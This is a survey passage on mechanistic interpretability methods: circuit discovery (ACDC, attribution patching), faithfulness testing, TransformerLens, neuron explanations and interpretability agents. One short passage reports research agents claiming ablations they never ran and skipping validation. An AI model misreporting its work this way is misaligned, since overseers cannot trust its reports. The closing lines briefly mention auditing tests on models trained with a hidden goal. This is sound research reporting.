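| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than, probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring, logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

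(In the docstring task, a small model fills in variable names in the documentation of a Python function.)

ACDC did best on all three tasks with KL divergence but worst on two of them with the task's own metric. The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used probability difference, the setting that scored 0.461. The circuit is a good result at one threshold, but it is weak evidence of how ACDC would do on a task where the correct circuit is unknown.

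The metrics behave differently partly because a circuit can outperform the model it came from. Removing a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference, so a search for a high logit difference discards that head. KL divergence penalises a departure from the full model in either direction, but ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers even with this metric. Its main IOI run returned nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and none of them were negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC did find negative name movers, but the graph had 443 edges and included heads that weren't in the published circuit. With logit difference, it didn't find them at any threshold.

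The choice of replacement values mattered just as much. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced the values on removed edges with zeros, but scored 0.679 and 0.200 when it used values from other inputs. On IOI, however, using zeros instead lowered ACDC's score with KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539.

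For the language models, the published circuits were an unreliable standard for judging ACDC's results. Conmy and colleagues expected them to include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. On the docstring task, ACDC selected a head that was not in the original eight-head circuit but that the circuit's discoverers had later added to improve performance.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for each edge it tests. The main IOI search took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate, now usually called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it is

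$\text{effect}(u \to v) \approx (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \dfrac{\partial F}{\partial x_v}$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $x_v$ is the input of $v$ and $F$ is the metric. The bracket is the change that patching would make, and the gradient is the rate at which the metric responds to small changes of that kind. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted outputs, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. That is enough to score every edge, where ACDC could need up to 32,000 runs on GPT-2 Small. Syed and colleagues reported that the estimate also recovered circuits better than all existing methods, ACDC included.

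A first-order approximation assumes that the metric keeps responding at the same rate throughout the change. This assumption fails in the toy circuit with two redundant heads, whose output is $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - p - q)$ for inputs $p$ and $q$. When both inputs are 1, a small reduction in either has no effect, so the gradient is zero and both appear irrelevant. HISP, which uses almost the same first-order formula, missed both inputs.

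In 2024 Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on a straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. In the toy formula, as $p$ and $q$ rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 during the first half and 0 during the second. The average is 0.5, so both inputs get credit, whereas ACDC would keep only one. EAP-IG takes more compute than plain EAP because it needs gradients at every point, but the number of points doesn't depend on the number of edges.

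All of these methods have to start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune edges for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small. For each behaviour, the program starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest and is rewarded for removing edges while keeping the circuit's predictions close to the full model's. Without further training, it found circuits for seven new behaviours. The circuit for one of them, choosing the pronoun in "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", had 628 edges, or 390 after brief extra training. A separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

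Attribution graphs use learned features as nodes in place of heads and MLP layers. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic obtained these features by training a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of a model's MLP layers from features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" that combine into one for a discussion of basketball. Holding the attention patterns fixed makes one feature's influence on another linear, so edges can be calculated exactly in the model where the transcoder replaces the MLP layers. The drawbacks are that a graph covers a single prompt, the transcoder reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, and, because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the heads attended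 where they did.

### Testing whether a circuit is real

Problem 6.46 was to find a metric that shows whether a proposed circuit is real. Nanda's favourite candidate was the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a name mover head's output depends only on which name is the right answer. The test replaces that output with the head's output on another sentence that has the same answer but a different place and object. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from any sentence. If the model's performance then drops, the hypothesis has left something out.

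ACDC applies a crude version of this test at every step, checking only whether an edge matters. Causal scrubbing can also test what information a component carries, but checking a detailed hypothesis takes a lot of compute because the number of paths through the network grows exponentially.

Problem 6.6 is to find where causal scrubbing fails. One weakness follows from its definition. The hypothesis that every part of the model matters always passes because it allows no swaps. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis is small and specific.

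One of the IOI circuit's discoverers later applied causal scrubbing to it. The average logit difference fell to 50% of the original when the hypothesis allowed MLP layers along every path, and to 22% when it allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads. Results varied widely between prompts. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the same circuit and used values from corrupted prompts everywhere outside it. The logit difference was then 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. These tests allowed different connections and used different replacements, so the IOI circuit doesn't have a single score.

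Most later work uses a simpler measure called faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

$f = \dfrac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated one −3.5 and the circuit 2.1, faithfulness is 5.6 / 7, or 0.8, which is the usual minimum. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

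Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about ablation. They argued that the ablation partly determines the circuit's task. If the values in the rest of the model come from a sentence with different names, the circuit only has to choose the name, but if they are set to zero, the circuit has to do everything. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

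The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes these choices so that methods are compared on the same tasks, models and prompts. Its circuit track measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and distinguishes circuits that perform the task well from those that closely match the full model. In the results published with the benchmark, the best methods were attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn a mask over the graph. The shared setup makes comparisons fairer, but a high rank still means only that a method's circuits are faithful under MIB's choice of ablation.

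### One circuit for each task?

A faithful circuit might still consist of parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They set that circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons in place of whole heads and MLP layers.

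| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task, while circuits of neurons were task-specific but varied between examples. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders on one model, with results much like those for neurons. A second attribution method showed the same broad contrast, but its circuits contained different components. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both. Circuits found by the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56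 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

The lack of specificity comes partly from using such coarse units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 23 components. In the EAP-IG circuits for the Gemma models, more than nine in ten components were MLP layers, so any two circuits from the same model must share most of their components. Removing that many MLP layers would probably damage performance on almost any task, much as ablating the first MLP layer breaks GPT-2 Small. Li and Subramani also removed whole components rather than edges, so their experiment could not show whether two tasks connect the same MLP layers differently.

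Rai and colleagues, who worked with edges, found results consistent with that possibility. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding, which involves tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. So the two tasks do have different circuits at the level of edges, although keeping only a circuit is a different test from removing it.

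Rai and colleagues then ran the same search on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had merged two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not show this.

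The same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

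Their remedy is to group the examples before looking for circuits. The program uses EAP-IG to list the edges that matter most for each example, clusters examples with similar lists, and finds a circuit for each cluster. When the data mixed different tasks, each cluster contained examples from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the clusters largely separated the variants, and the resulting circuits showed a clear division in four cases and a weaker one in a fifth. Random grouping produced a division in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In these within-task tests, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know.

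## Shared software and explanations written by language models

Activation patching requires reading and changing values inside a model while it runs. When Nanda left Anthropic for independent research, he found good open-source tools for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. So he wrote TransformerLens, a Python library inspired by Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool.

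The library loads a model, can store any internal value as the model processes a prompt, and lets a researcher change values during the run with functions called hooks. Activation patching, for example, needs only a hook that replaces a value with a stored one.

TransformerLens gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, so a researcher can run the same code on another model by changing the name of the model to load. Nanda relied on this in his post when he suggested testing a method by studying a circuit closely in one model and then trying the method on a related one, such as the five copies of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds. If each model needed its own code, a difference between two results could come from the code.

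### TransformerLens 3.0

Early versions achieved this uniformity by reimplementing every architecture inside the library. Adding an architecture took a lot of work, so the library lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and any departure from the original code could introduce a bug. Larson (2026) announced *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April. It keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and wraps it in an adapter that gives its parts their common names. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

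Version 3.0 also leaves a model's weights as Hugging Face supplies them. The old loader altered them by default, in ways that preserved the model's predictions but made direct logit attribution simpler. The final layer normalisation in a model like GPT-2 computes

$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \dfrac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + \beta$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The old loader merged $\gamma$ into $W_U$, the matrix that produces the logits, so a researcher could multiply a head's output by $W_U$ directly. With unprocessed weights, the same calculation omits $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 3 in one dimension and 0.5 in another, the calculation understates what a head writes to the first and overstates what it writes to the second.

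The old loader also centred $W_U$, which shifts every logit by the same amount. This leaves probabilities and logit differences unchanged but alters a component's apparent effect on a single token's logit.

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, an extra call to `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. The call is easy to miss because the old names for internal values still work, so an analysis from 2023 can run on the new loader without an error but give different attributions. Activation patching scored by logit difference should be unaffected, since the processing doesn't change what the model computes.

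### Detecting heads

Problems 6.18 to 6.20 ask for detectors of three kinds of head, and TransformerLens includes all three. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, duplicate-token heads to an earlier copy of the current token, and induction heads to the token after that copy. The detector compares a head's attention pattern $A$ with a grid $D$ that contains 1 wherever such a head should attend and 0 elsewhere:

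$\text{score} = \dfrac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}$

Suppose the input is "lamp seven green cup lamp seven green cup". At the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "seven", and at the second "seven", to the first "green". If a head's attention weights on the expected tokens are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 across the second copy, they average 0.8, which clearly marks it as an induction head. The formula gives this head only 0.4, and would give a perfect head only 0.5, because it also averages over the four tokens in the first copy, which have no earlier match.

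A high induction score shows only how a head behaves on random tokens, which is less than the name "induction head" suggests. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes this behaviour from the two-head mechanism that researchers found in small models, since other mechanisms can produce the same scores. Random text also contains nothing else a head might respond to, so a head that does something different on ordinary text may perform induction on random text. Two name movers from the IOI circuit are in the top 10% of GPT-2 Small's heads on both standard induction scores, as are two of the circuit's induction heads. This test alone is therefore not enough for Problem 6.24, which is about detecting the roles in the IOI circuit.

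*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) looked at heads on ordinary text instead. HeadVis is an Anthropic tool that plots heads by various metrics and shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly to some token. Nanda had suggested ranking texts in almost the same way in problem 6.28, on finding revealing examples for heads. In Claude Haiku 3.5, early induction heads often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words share an "ee" sound. The induction score doesn't measure this kind of matching, because it only covers repeated tokens.

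Researchers already knew that another head measured the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also linked the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and it linked the pieces of long words. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that wasn't apparent from the examples.

Nanda's proposed "wiki" of heads (6.26) was to have a row for each head and a score for each known role. The public HeadVis demonstration for Gemma 3 1B comes close, since it covers every head in the model, but users still have to work out the roles from the metrics and examples. Nanda's separate scores could at least have recorded several roles for the line-width head, which a single label would have misdescribed.

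### Maximum activating examples

Neuroscope, Nanda's website, showed each neuron's maximum activating examples, the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, for a range of models.

Such texts can mislead, as Nanda warned. For example, a neuron might reach 10 on Python import statements and 5 on the names of rivers. Its top texts may all be Python if the collection includes code, or all be about rivers if the collection is web text with no code. In each case the neuron seems to have one meaning, which is the illusion in problem 6.37.

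Several neighbouring problems suggest checks. One is to look at texts that activate the neuron less strongly, such as those near the median (6.34), which would reveal the rivers. Another is to compare the top texts with the tokens whose logits the neuron raises most (6.32). A third is to shorten a text to the least that still activates the neuron (6.36). Neuron to Graph, a program that Nanda helped develop, automates a similar process. It replaces tokens in the top texts to test which ones matter, then builds a graph of the sequences that activate the neuron.

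Neuroscope's data became part of Neuronpedia, a site that began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. Neuronpedia also used data and code from OpenAI's attempt to have a language model explain neurons.

### GPT-4 as the reader

Problem 6.39 asks whether GPT-3 could spot trends in a neuron's top texts. Four months after the post, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried this with GPT-4 on GPT-2 XL:

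1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees texts with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. The explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not what effect it then has. For example, the model might use a neuron that responds to full stops to predict a capital letter or to count sentences.

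In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" didn't activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence. Among the 300 explanations, a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict greater accuracy.

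The way texts are sampled for scoring helps explain the gap. Suppose GPT-4's explanation is that a neuron detects the years 2000 and 2001, but the neuron responds only to 2000. The five strongly activating texts all contain 2000, so they can't reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

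Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons as the explanations implied. For a neuron said to represent years, they took its value from a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", put it into a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles described. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than the error rates are, because changing one neuron would do little if many neurons represent a year together.

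Cost was another limitation, but it has since fallen. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could explain 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Agents that run their own experiments

OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as a researcher does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 prompts and a list of the components in a known circuit, and had to explain what each component did. The agent could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens and patch activations. It also wrote its own pairs of prompts for patching, as Nanda wanted GPT-3 to do in problem 6.40. A final step grouped components with similar roles.

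Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses. GPT-5 judged how well the agent's explanations matched the human ones. The agent used its tools an average of 14.2 times per component. It did about as well as a baseline in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass. Both agreed with the published explanations often but not consistently.

Some of the disagreements may have come from errors in the published work. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

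Agreement was also hard to interpret because Claude may have memorised the IOI circuit. When asked about the circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the analysis, however, it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original terminology. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

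To see whether Claude was using the experimental results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with a shuffled version of themselves:

$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$

Accuracy on the IOI task changed little at lower noise levels but dropped substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Claude was therefore using the data, not only reciting the circuit from memory. The stable accuracy at lower noise doesn't show whether Claude also relied on memory, because much of the real pattern survives. If a head gives one name an attention weight of 0.8, that name still has at least 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The test also can't rule out that memory helped Claude interpret the real results.

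Haklay and colleagues then proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, giving one the other's weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between two heads is

$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$

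where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the predicted probabilities. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the silhouette score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. It is negative when the head is closer to another group than to its own.

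| Average silhouette score | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The automated groupings scored higher than random ones on every task but usually lower than the published ones. The measure can help choose the best of several runs, but it does not test whether the descriptions are right. A correct group of name movers would get the same score even if the agent had labelled them induction heads.

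### Circuits the agents couldn't have memorised

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memorisation problem with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers. Each transformer implements a short program, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Training keeps the program's steps in known components while making the weights look more natural. The correct role of each of the 163 components is therefore known, and an agent is much less likely to know these circuits from published work.

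Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), observes a component, proposes a role for it and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, for up to three attempts in total. Finally, it gives each component one of five role labels and describes in words what the component does and what task the whole circuit performs.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
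|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents look better when judged by their role labels than by their descriptions. One label, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 44%. Qwen3-Coder labelled two-thirds of the components correctly even though its descriptions were poor. The task scores also overstate how well the agent analyses circuits, because it sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs and can sometimes guess the task from them.

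The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, during validation. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were less thorough. In one case, the agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then tested only whether the component mattered on spam words. That test could not show whether the component used earlier tokens.

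Without a fixed procedure, agents may skip validation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model as HyVE. It identified as many tasks correctly as HyVE did, but intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four. Agents' reports can hide such omissions. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about checking research done by agents, describes agents claiming to have run ablations that weren't in their code.

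Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini's descriptions had been the best on the small transformers, but here they often named a component as the cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that scores on AgenticInterpBench may not carry over to natural circuits.

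### Comparing two models

Problems 6.49 to 6.58 ask for tools that find what differs between two models, now usually called model diffing. Nanda's simplest suggestion was to run both models on the same text and find the tokens where their log probabilities differ most (6.50). This metric can exaggerate differences between very unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, their log probabilities differ by 6.9, although both probabilities are effectively zero. Nanda's list of possible metrics includes one that treats every log probability below −5 as −5, which would make this difference zero.

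When two models have the same internal structure, a researcher can also compare their weights (6.55), activations (6.56) and direct logit attributions (6.57), or patch activations on a text where one model does much better (6.58). These comparisons are especially useful for studying fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a chatbot or gives it a narrower skill.

In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, including Nanda, studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The average difference contained readable traces of the fine-tuning data. Adding it to the model's activations during generation made the model produce text similar in form and subject to that data. An agent with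 access to these differences worked out the purpose of the fine-tuning better than agents that could only prompt the model.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. In tests where one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it, narrow training may let the second team succeed by detecting a trace that more varied training wouldn't leave.
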